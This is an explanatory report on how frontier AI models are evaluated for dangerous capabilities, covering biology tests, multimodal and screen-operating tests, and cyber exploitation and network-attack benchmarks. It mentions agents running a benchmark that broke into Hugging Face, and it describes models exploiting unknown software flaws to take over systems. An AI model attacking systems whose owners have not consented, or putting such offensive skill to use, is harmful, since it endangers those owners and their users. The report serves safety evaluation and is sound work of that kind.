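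In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on the public biology tests that Ho and Berg examined. By June 2025, they had clearly passed the experts and were approaching perfect scores on most of the tests. Ho and Berg considered WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated. The short-answer version of ProtocolQA was still difficult for OpenAI's models more than a year later, so changing the format can keep a set of questions useful for longer.

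OpenAI uses the term more loosely. It says TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation, and it is considering retiring the test, even though Astra answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. This is probably because a higher score would not change the risk category of a model already above the expert mark. The test can still rank models, but it no longer helps OpenAI decide which safeguards a model needs.

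SecureBio has responded partly by publishing models' scores on a dashboard, where it plans to watch for saturation. The dashboard covers models from nine companies over more than three years, all tested with the same settings. According to SecureBio, the best models have outscored its human experts and are still improving.

Harder questions keep a test useful for longer but make it harder to check. If only a handful of people know the answers, few can write the questions, fewer can review them, and almost nobody is left to provide a human baseline.

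### Do high scores mean high risk?

Ho and Berg argued that low scores on these tests are more informative about biological risk than high scores. A model that does badly probably adds little risk, because someone building a weapon would need at least this much knowledge. A model that does well may or may not add much, because the person would need more than knowledge.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 20% chance that a new model could give an amateur dangerous help. Suppose also that a dangerous model would get a high score 95% of the time, while a harmless one would do so 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is dangerous is then

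- after a low score: (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 3%
- after a high score: (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 28%

The low score nearly rules out that the model is dangerous, while the high score hardly changes the estimate. If the test is so easy that harmless models also get high scores 95% of the time, a high score leaves the estimate at 20%. Saturation is therefore a problem for risk assessment as well as for ranking models.

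Evaluators can accept all of this and still defend the tests, because a low score is an easy way to rule out serious risk and an expert-level score is a reason for precaution. Anthropic took such a precaution in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. It said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make such weapons. Astra scored above the expert marks on three of OpenAI's four tests, so OpenAI similarly treated it as High in biology as a precaution, and said laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion.

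Ho and Berg largely agreed with Anthropic's decision. They did not think the existing tests were strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they thought the possibility was plausible enough to justify protections. The remaining disagreement is about how much a company should do on this basis. Precaution is easy to defend when the possible harm is enormous and the safeguards impose little burden, but this becomes harder as the safeguards hinder more legitimate research. An expert-level score cannot show whether the benefit of the safeguards justifies the lost research.

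A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model's best performance and the other tests also gave low scores. OpenAI did not lower Astra's rating after its low ProtocolQA score, because the model had passed the other three thresholds.

Ho and Berg also criticised how little companies disclosed about their unpublished tests. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed rubric for planning an attack could help an attacker. But companies also left out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores or how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance. A company that expects a bad result to delay a release has a reason not to test too thoroughly, so Ho and Berg suggested that people might trust outside evaluators more.

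### Knowledge and completed work

Question tests show that a model can supply knowledge on demand. Someone who asks these models a clear, specialised question about laboratory work will often get an answer as good as an expert's. This matters for threat models in which the attacker has no specialist to consult, especially when the questions are about troubleshooting, where beginners are likely to get stuck.

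The tests do not show that anyone could finish a project with a model's help. The question writer has already identified the problem and supplied the relevant details, which a beginner might not recognise as important. The tests also score each answer separately, while in a real project an unnoticed mistake can affect everything that follows.

SecureBio found a mistake of this kind when three of its scientists spent about 22 hours talking with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. They were generally impressed, but at one point the model drew a false conclusion from a published paper and kept defending it until the expert pointed out the error, which a beginner might have missed.

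Sceptics of AI-driven biological risk put more weight on physical obstacles, particularly manual skill and access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg accepted that written tests hardly measure either. But they thought the sceptics might be overstating the importance of manual skill, because expert virologists do not seem to consider it much more important than other obstacles. They also noted that quite a lot of people already have access to suitable laboratories.

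Harder questions will not settle this disagreement, because no written test can establish whether a beginner using GPT-5.6 Sol could run a laboratory experiment from start to finish, as the human experts it outscored can. Answering that requires laboratory trials with people. For the parts of the work done on a computer, evaluators can have the model attempt the task itself. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes one such set of tasks, designed to test what models can do rather than what they know.

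## Tests with images, audio and computer screens

A beginner who cannot describe a laboratory problem in words, as the writer of a test question can, may still be able to photograph a failed experiment and ask a model what went wrong. Image input also lets an agent read a screen and operate software that has no programming interface (a way for other programs to send it commands). A model may also be able to work out where someone is from a picture, even if the person never said.

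### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known image test of a dangerous capability is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, presented in April 2025. It has 322 questions on practical virology, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. Each describes a laboratory situation and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test focuses on dual-use methods, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and leaves out material that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

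SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists, with an average of almost six years' research experience, contributed more than 500 questions for the test from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. The scores below use the multiple-response format, in which a model gets no credit for a question if it misses a true statement or selects a false one.

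For the human baseline, virologists named their areas of expertise, and SecureBio gave each of them questions from those areas. They had not written or reviewed the questions they answered, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) notes that they could use the internet. Their average score was only 22.1%.

SecureBio compared a model with each virologist on the questions that virologist had answered, and counted how many virologists the model beat. The table gives three results from 2025 and one from April 2026.

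| Model | Score on the full test | Position among the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75th percentile |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81st percentile |
| o3 | 43.8% | Above 94% of them |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 52.0% | Above all of them |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had already beaten the median virologist. Google released it in February 2024, so models had this ability for more than a year before anyone published the test that revealed it. GPT-5.5 refused none of the questions and was the first OpenAI model to beat every expert. SecureBio had seen only one other model do so, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

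All-or-nothing scoring makes the gap between models and people look larger than scoring each statement separately would. If every question had six independent statements, a score of 22.1% would correspond to judging about 78% of statements correctly, and 52% to about 90%. The experts therefore probably judged most statements correctly, even though they seldom got every statement in a question right.

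The specialists' baseline score of 22% in their own fields may also raise doubts about the answer key. SecureBio says each answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and that individual experts matched this consensus less often than it had expected. It thinks the models do well because their training data contains the views of many specialists. But it also found a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the key, and the models may have been right. Such errors in the key would lower the models' scores, so they don't explain why the models beat the experts. A more serious possibility is that some questions have several defensible answers and the models are better at guessing which one a panel would choose. That skill would be less useful in the lab than readers might infer from the scores.

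People also disagree about who could benefit. One objection is that only someone with considerable expertise could ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where they get stuck, and the VCT covers the problems that virologists think beginners are least likely to solve alone. Photographs strengthen this reply because they can contain details that a beginner would not think to mention. However, experts chose the images in the test, whereas a beginner might photograph the wrong thing or not notice that anything had gone wrong.

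AI Frontiers goes much further and argues that public access to such models raises biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because a few hundred people have trained in the top virology programmes while hundreds of millions can use a chatbot. That conclusion would follow only if a chatbot made its users roughly as capable as those virologists, which a question-and-answer test cannot show. SecureBio is more modest and says the VCT does not measure hazardousness as such, since scientists use all of its methods every day for beneficial work.

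### One test and three uses

Developers use the VCT to judge catastrophic risk. Anthropic includes it among the tests for CB-1, its threshold for models that can help people with basic training make known weapons. OpenAI uses it as one of four tests for its High threshold in biology. GPT-6 Astra scored above the expert mark on the VCT.

Reflection, which lets anyone download its models, reached a different conclusion from a similar result. In July 2026, SecureBio released a second version of the VCT with 279 questions, of which 107 are text only. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Reflection's model Beam with 12 other open models on those 107 questions. Beam tied for third place with 52%, compared with 21.1% for human experts. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially add to the threat from comparable open models.

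The ratings differ mostly because the companies use different baselines. OpenAI compares against the tools of 2021, while Reflection compares against models that anyone can already download. Two of those models, GLM-5.2 and Inkling 1T, scored higher than Beam. By Reflection's standard, once one company has released a model that outperforms virologists, every other company could do the same. Reflection also used evidence besides the VCT, including a small trial with beginners.

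### How much the images contribute

Beam's 52% and GPT-5.5's 52.0% are not equivalent because they come from different sets of questions. GPT-5.5's score is for the full first version of the test, in which more than two-thirds of the questions have images. Beam's score is for only the text questions in the second version, and Reflection warns against reading it as a score on the full test.

Images do not seem to have made much difference to the experts, who scored 22.1% on questions from the full first version, which includes images, and 21.1% on the text questions of the second. The comparison is rough, because the two versions differ in other ways. *Reasoning4Sciences* cites work which found that the main trends among models already appear on text-only questions. A tester may therefore need little more than text questions to find out whether models are improving or have passed the experts.

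The gap between a model's scores on text questions and image questions does not show how much the images contribute, because the questions themselves differ. A small gap therefore does not mean that the model can ignore the images. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) used a test based on the licensing exam for American nuclear reactor operators. One model scored 47.2% on the text questions and 71.3% on those with a figure. The gap reversed after the model was trained further and given reference documents to consult, although the figures were the same. It then scored 82.5% on the text questions and 68.4% on those with a figure.

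A better method is to ask the same questions with and without their images. *OmniVCBench* (2026), a test built on figures from biology papers, did this with a sample of 300 questions. Each had six options, so guessing would give 16.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.3% with the images and 34.7% without them, so the images accounted for a little over half of its 40.6-point advantage over guessing.

The other 18 points came from clues in the wording, general knowledge of biology, and possibly papers the model had seen in training. A high score on an image test therefore partly measures what the model already knows. For the VCT, the same comparison would show how much a beginner gains by sending a photograph instead of a description. The real gain could be larger, though, because a beginner's description would probably be worse than the one an expert wrote for the test.

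### Reading scientific figures

FigQA tests whether a model can interpret figures from biology papers. Like ProtocolQA, it belongs to the LAB-Bench collection. A summary of Anthropic's system card for *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model scored 89.0% with tools, compared with 77.0% for human experts and 75.1% for the older Opus 4.6. Without tools, it scored 79.7%, according to *Section 6* of the summary. Much of its lead over the experts came from using the tools to examine figures more closely, by cropping images and analysing them with code.

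Changes in grading can also shift such scores. Anthropic replaced the model that graded the answers because the old one had made errors with formatting, then retested its earlier models to make the comparison fair.

Anthropic reports FigQA as a measure of general ability. Reading figures is relevant to biological risk because papers often put their key results in them, and someone repeating published work has to understand those results. But biology students need the same skill, and the questions do not concentrate on dangerous topics. FigQA is therefore more useful as a warning that text-only tests may miss relevant abilities than as evidence that a model has reached a weapons threshold.

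A model may also have seen published figures in training. To avoid this problem, one of SecureBio's scientists showed GPT-5.5 two figures from an unpublished study. SecureBio reports that the model interpreted both correctly, judged their significance properly, and gave a more complete reading than GPT-5.4. This is some evidence that the skill does not depend on memory, though two figures are a very small sample.

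### Photographs of people and places

A model can look at buildings, plants, road markings or the language on a sign for clues to where a photograph was taken. To test this, evaluators need photographs whose location they know. They have to remove the location data that many cameras store in the file, and can then measure how far the model's guess is from the true location.

The choice of photographs matters a lot. Recognising famous landmarks adds little to what an ordinary image search can do. Naming the right city from a picture of an unremarkable street is more impressive, but is seldom enough to find a person. A useful test would therefore report how often the model's guess is within walking distance of the right place, and compare this with what a person could do using image search and maps.

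The most obvious harms are stalking and harassment. These can be terrible for the victim but fall far short of the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so this ability fits better under ordinary misuse. It could still be a small part of a larger threat, for example if an attacker used photographs to learn about a building.

OpenAI also tests more broadly for ordinary misuse by giving a model disallowed requests that combine text and images and measuring how often it responds safely. These tests measure the model's safeguards rather than its capabilities. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a decline in the hate category was not statistically significant.

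### Voice

Testers can measure the effect of voice input by reading a written test aloud to the model and comparing the two scores. If the scores are equal, voice makes the model more convenient to use without giving people more knowledge. That convenience might matter a little in a laboratory, where someone wearing gloves can talk more easily than type. Testers should also test safeguards separately with spoken requests, because a model that refuses a written request may not refuse the same request in speech.

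A model that produces speech could be used to impersonate people. Most impersonation of this kind is fraud, which is ordinary misuse, but an attacker could also use a convincing voice to persuade an employee to give away a password. A test for that threat would have to measure how often the model deceives people, and how much more often than a human caller does, because its accuracy on spoken questions would not predict this.

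### Operating a computer by its screen

Agents usually work through text commands, but much software offers only windows, buttons and forms. To use such software, an agent receives a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, and then looks at the next screenshot. This lets it operate programs such as an old company portal or the software that runs a machine. Guiding a laboratory robot by webcam photographs is a related ability.

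*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a difficult test of this skill, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to submit an expenses claim by following a tutorial, finding the right amount among messy receipts, and looking up bank and email records. It also has to notice a new message that changes the task and ask the user about an inconsistency instead of guessing.

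The test gives a partial score and a binary score. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and the partial score gives credit for the ones the agent has met by the end. The binary score counts only tasks with full marks. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports results for two newer agents.

| Agent | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |
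| Qwen-CUA | 18.5% | 48.4% |

The two scores can be far apart even when an agent rarely makes mistakes. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints, its partial score would average 95%, but it would complete only about 25% of the tasks (0.95^27). The scores can also rank agents differently. Qwen-CUA-Max is ahead of Opus 4.8 on the binary score and behind on the partial one, although a difference of 0.6 points is less than one task out of 108.

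Whether the binary or the partial score matters more depends on the threat. The binary score is usually the better guide for an agent working alone, because an operation that stops halfway may achieve nothing. If a person can take over, the partial score shows how much work the agent might save them. Partial completion can also do harm by itself, for instance if the agent deletes something before it gets stuck.

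Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the older test. The typical task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes, so that score is weak evidence of how well the model handles long tasks. On the new test, agents failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task and did not check their work. They seldom failed because they could not click the right button. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors.

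Some of these weaknesses may disappear with better software around the model. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a harness that combines screen control with text commands, while most of the original results came from agents that used only the screen. A higher score with such a harness would show that the agent can do more office work, but not necessarily that it uses the screen better.

Anthropic reports its OSWorld scores as a measure of general ability. An agent that scores well could use a wider range of systems if it had other dangerous skills, but the score alone does not show that it can cause severe harm. OpenAI has also used realistic computer environments to test what models are inclined to do. It says Astra was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in these environments, such as making unauthorised transactions or deleting data.

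### Were the gaps safe to ignore?

One view in 2024 was that developers could safely ignore gaps in their testing of images and sound. This was plausible at the time because most hazardous knowledge is available as text, and a model that does badly on written questions is unlikely to become dangerous just because it can also process images.

Later results support part of this view. On the VCT, a developer that skipped the images would still have learned from the text questions that models had overtaken virologists. But text-only tests are much less reliable for judging how much help a model can give. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on biology figures fell by more than 22 points without the images, and a text-only test cannot show whether a model can operate software through its screen. The gaps in testing were also easier to excuse when models were far below the experts, whereas a missing test could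 change the decision about a model near a threshold.

Testing with audio and video still has obvious gaps. SecureBio's published assessment of GPT-5.5 had one question-based test that used images and none that used audio or video. Video could matter in biology because it can show the hand movement that spoiled an experiment, while a photograph shows only the result. Sceptics of biological risk cite manual skill as one of the obstacles. A test could show a model recordings of laboratory work with harmless materials and ask it to identify the mistakes. OSWorld 2.0 includes some tasks where the screen changes between the agent's observation and its action, but these test office work.

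Even still images have received little attention in some fields. *Reasoning4Sciences* found that the great majority of work on reasoning models in immunology uses only text, with the VCT as a notable exception. The paper found no studies that applied image-and-text reasoning models to microscope images or other standard kinds of immunological imaging.

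## Coding tests: finding and exploiting software flaws

Many cyberattacks begin with a flaw in a program. Testers check whether a model can find and exploit one by giving an agent real software on an isolated machine. These tests supplied most of the evidence for OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating of GPT-6 Astra.

### Programming skill and offensive skill

In an ordinary programming test, the model adds a feature or repairs a known bug, and the testers run the new code to check that it works. In an offensive test, the program usually works already, and the model has to find an input that makes it do something its developers never intended. The model may also have to show that an attacker could use the flaw to take control. Security researchers call code or input that takes advantage of such a flaw an exploit.

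Programming and exploiting software flaws both involve reading unfamiliar code, using tools and learning from failed attempts, so a model that programs badly will probably be a poor attacker. Programming skill may not be enough, though, because exploitation often depends on specialised knowledge of how computers manage memory and contain misbehaving programs, which many good programmers never need to learn.

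Extra training can also raise a model's offensive skill. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra, for security work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on the ExploitGym exploitation test, compared with 42.4% for Astra.

Refusals can make the difference look much larger. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in another test, RemoteExploitBench. Astra refused them all, even with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access for defensive work. Astra's score of zero therefore reflects its safeguards and doesn't measure its ability.

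### From quizzes to real software

The earliest cybersecurity tests for language models used multiple-choice questions, according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. Testers then borrowed puzzles from hacking competitions or wrote similar ones. These capture-the-flag exercises require a model to act, but they are often unrealistic because the designer plants a flaw for someone to find. Newer tests use flaws in real programs or combine several tasks into one operation.

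Models improved rapidly on the puzzles. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives OpenAI's scores on one capture-the-flag test as 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag test because it was saturated.

A computer can also score many of the newer tests. In ExploitGym, the target machine holds a freshly generated flag, which the agent cannot have memorised in training. The agent gets credit only if it retrieves the flag by running its own code on that machine. If the task is only to find a flaw, the checker can run the agent's input on two versions of the software, one from before the flaw was repaired and one from after. An input that causes a failure only in the older version has probably triggered the right flaw.

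An agent can still pass these checks by reaching the flag through an unrelated flaw or a shortcut, so ExploitGym uses a second model to confirm that the exploit relied on the intended flaw. OpenAI also found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws, did not identify the faulty part of the software accurately enough, so OpenAI added an agent that reviews the model's work and checks whether fixing the code blamed for the flaw stops the exploit.

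### Tests on published flaws

Most public tests use flaws that have already been reported and fixed, and give the model the old version of the software. The table shows the automated tests that OpenAI used for Astra, including some of its own. The descriptions and the Sandbox Bench scores come from OpenAI. The other scores are from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which notes that the highest of them come from tests without the public version's safeguards. V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of interactive web pages.

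| Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit published V8 flaws, with credit for partial progress | 41 | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit V8 flaws published after Astra's training data ends | 20 | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Turn a published flaw into a working exploit | 869 | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in browsers' JavaScript engines | 183 | 79.1% | 85.4% |
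| SRE-Bench | Work out what a program does without its source code (one attempt) | 262 | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software similar to what OpenAI uses internally | 22 | 4.5% | 45.5% |

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets with each flaw. Its grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. It combines the results of five attempts, and one complete success earns full marks for that flaw. A model that got halfway on every flaw would score 50% without producing a working exploit. Astra scored 100% even when OpenAI set it to reason as little as possible.

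ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress and covers a wider range of software. Of its 869 flaws, 502 are in ordinary programs, 181 are in V8 and 186 are in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. A score of 42.4% means about 368 working exploits.

Anthropic has used tests based on OSS-Fuzz and Firefox. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that looks for flaws in open-source programs by feeding them unexpected inputs. In the test based on it, a model tries to make these programs crash and is graded on how serious the worst crash is. The Firefox test depends less on finding flaws. It measures how often a model can turn flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits.

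Anthropic's rediscovery test also measures how well models find flaws, using 1,829 that were already published. Help Net Security reported scores of 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 therefore missed about 190 flaws, 44% fewer than the roughly 342 that Opus 5.5 missed. With so many flaws in the test, the standard error of each score is less than one percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

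A rediscovery rate does not measure how many false alarms a model raises. A tool that flagged every line of code would find every flaw but be useless. Some evidence on false alarms exists for an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, which reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8%. The rate could differ among the unreviewed reports.

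### Memory or skill?

A model may do well on published flaws because they were in its training data. OpenAI saw a clear case of this in one ExploitBench task. Astra failed to exploit the task's flaw, but succeeded with a method it derived from a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI acknowledges that such recall may have inflated Astra's perfect score.

To reduce the problem, OpenAI built the June–August version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, down from 100%, but the two scores don't seem directly comparable. The 39.0% appears to be the share of single attempts that fully succeed, while the 100% combines five attempts and includes partial credit. By the pass@k formula, a 39% chance of success per attempt gives about a 92% chance of at least one success in five. The formula overestimates this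 chance when flaws differ in difficulty, but the difference in scoring could still explain much of the fall.

Astra scored more than three times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on the newer flaws, so its lead probably does not come mainly from remembering old ones. But twenty flaws is a small sample, and all of them are in one piece of software. OpenAI also reports that during this test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have learned from published reports.

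Another solution is to use private software. SRE-Bench takes its tasks from 19 programs that its designers developed privately. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so it can analyse programs it has never seen. SRE-Bench does not measure whether Astra can exploit them.

Many computers run old software because their owners have not installed the latest patches. For someone attacking one of these computers, a method the model remembers is as useful as one it works out itself. Anthropic uses the term "N-day" for flaws that are known but not yet widely patched. Contamination matters more for claims that a model can break into well-maintained systems.

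### The cost of unknown flaws

Testers can avoid contamination by using zero-days, which are flaws that the software's makers do not know about, but these are expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a request to EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Chris Canal, EquiStamp's chief executive, said that doing this responsibly would mean bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments for information about the flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

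At those prices, the flaws for a 20-task test would cost $1 million to $2 million, and those for a test as large as ExploitGym would cost $43 million to $87 million. To reuse the test, the testers would have to keep the flaws secret, which would leave everyone who runs the software exposed. If they reported the flaws so that the makers could repair them, the test would no longer be based on unknown flaws.

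One AI company dismissed Canal's concern and told him its model could search for new flaws on the open internet. That would save money, but the owners of those systems have not agreed to let them be used as test targets. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running ExploitGym. OpenAI later tested Astra on an updated version of ExploitGym that keeps the agent offline throughout.

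Developers can also build their own tests of unknown flaws. All but one of the flaws in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench were zero-days, and Astra succeeded on ten of the 22 targets while Sol succeeded on one. Building such a test is harder for an outside tester with less money and limited access to the best models.

A cheaper approach is to let the model look for flaws that the testers do not know about either. The testers install current software on their own machines and set a goal that a program can check, such as reading protected data. They do not have to buy a flaw, and the model cannot have memorised one that nobody has found. However, failures are hard to interpret, because there may have been no usable flaw to find.

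### Irregular's tests of Astra

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* uses this approach in FrontierCyber, one of its three suites. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Some require finding a new flaw, while others can involve a known flaw in a realistic configuration. Irregular sorts the challenges into four groups by expected difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
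|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The predicted difficulty levels do not match the results very well. Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. Models may struggle with different things than the people who made the predictions do, or the predictions may be poor. Either way, the difficulty groups are not a reliable scale for measuring a model's ability.

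The zero in the Elite group is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the group has only seven challenges, according to OpenAI's system card. A model with a 20% chance of solving each one would fail all seven about 21% of the time (0.8^7).

Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and ran its own code there, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's protective layers, so a real attacker would need a second flaw to get past that layer.

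Irregular's Atomic Challenges are 22 narrower tasks in three areas. Astra's average success rate was 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for Sol, and 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94%. In evasion, which means avoiding detection, Astra barely improved on Sol, scoring 52% compared with 51%.

CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which a model must plan an operation, carry it out and recover from mistakes. Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average and solved nine scenarios at least once. Sol succeeded in 27% and solved six. Irregular previously reported that no model could solve any of the multi-stage scenarios in its new suite, which may have been an earlier form of this test.

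Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price for both models per token, the unit of text that AI companies bill for. This matters because attackers can afford more attempts when each one is cheaper.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. By 1 September, it had enough evidence to conclude that the model had reached that level. The evidence included the automated tests, Irregular's assessment and two experiments by OpenAI's own experts.

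The experts asked Astra to compromise a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened against attack. They supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra had web access, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (additional agents working on parts of the same task).

Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. It used previously unreported flaws in both cases.

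These results are strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws with very little human help. They are weaker evidence that it can do this in many hardened critical systems, as OpenAI's threshold requires, because two targets are not many and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The two findings do not necessarily conflict, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning and Irregular's "fully hardened" targets may have had stronger protections than the ones OpenAI's experts chose. Astra also exploited unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and databases during Irregular's tests, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's experts happened to pick two easy targets. The Critical rating therefore seems reasonable, though OpenAI had to extrapolate from a small number of systems. A drawback of the rating is that OpenAI expected the stronger safeguards to hinder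 some legitimate security work.

### GPT-6.2

OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber in early November 2026 and to both GPT-6.2 models later that month. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports on an internal test using V8 and Chrome flaws published between June and August. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol did so in 50.5%.

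Infobae gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 31.5%, but noze lists 39.0% for what appears to be the same test. A change in the harness, settings or scoring could explain the difference, but the reason is unclear. GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement over GPT-6 Astra is 22 points using Infobae's figure and 14.5 points using noze's. Infobae's figures are probably the safer comparison because they were published together.

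Irregular's tests suggest less progress. GPT-6.2 Astra again found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used systems, but no model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. thezvi sees no improvement over GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's results, but a moderate gain across the tests as a whole. He also suggests that OpenAI may need a level above Critical. Without one, even a large improvement would leave a model's cybersecurity rating unchanged.

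Users may not notice the gain, because OpenAI tightened its safeguards at the same time. OpenAI acknowledges that the GPT-6.2 models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity tasks.

### The same skill in defence

Defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it, so they benefit from the same skill as attackers. They can also use exploits to decide which flaws to repair first. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in Firefox that earlier testing had missed, and its exploitation skills helped show that 30 known problems were worse than previously reported. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has repaired many of the newly found flaws, partly with patches the model proposed.

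Defenders have some advantages. They usually have the source code, can search it for flaws before releasing a product, and do not have to hide what they are doing. Skill at evasion is therefore much less useful to them than skill at finding flaws.

Attackers have an advantage because one good flaw may be enough. Defenders have to write a fix and install it on every affected machine, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Writing and installing fixes is much slower than finding flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of them, or about 12%.

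Companies cannot easily remove the offensive part of this skill, so they try to control who can use it. With Daybreak Blue access, Astra completed all of OpenAI's test tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws. OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers of Daybreak Red, a more permissive programme that requires separate approval.

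## Simulated attacks on whole networks

An attacker who exploits one flaw usually gains control of one program or machine. To do serious damage, they may have to explore the network, move between machines, collect passwords and find the data or system they want. Testers use cyber ranges to measure whether a model can do all of this. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent gets a goal and works towards it over many steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly uses ranges to test the leading models.

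### From puzzles to operations

The system in a capture-the-flag puzzle always has a weakness, and the model no longer needs what it has learned once it has the flag. On a network, most machines may be of no use to the attack, and a password found in the second hour may not become useful until the tenth.

Puzzle scores are therefore a poor guide to how a whole operation will go. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved expert-level puzzles 73% of the time in April 2026. At that rate, it would complete an attack of 32 independent steps about once in 24,000 attempts (0.73^32), but it succeeded on AISI's 32-step range in three attempts out of ten. If the steps were independent, a 30% chance of completing all 32 would require a success rate of about 96% on each. Many of the steps are probably easier than an expert puzzle, and an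 agent can often retry a failed step.

Models with similar puzzle scores can also perform differently on a range. UC Today noted that Mythos Preview did not do dramatically better than rivals such as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on isolated tasks, but its lead was clearer on the range.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's 32-step range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small company network, from the first exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. AISI reports how many steps the agent completes on average and how many attempts complete all 32. The table includes later results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

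| Model | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
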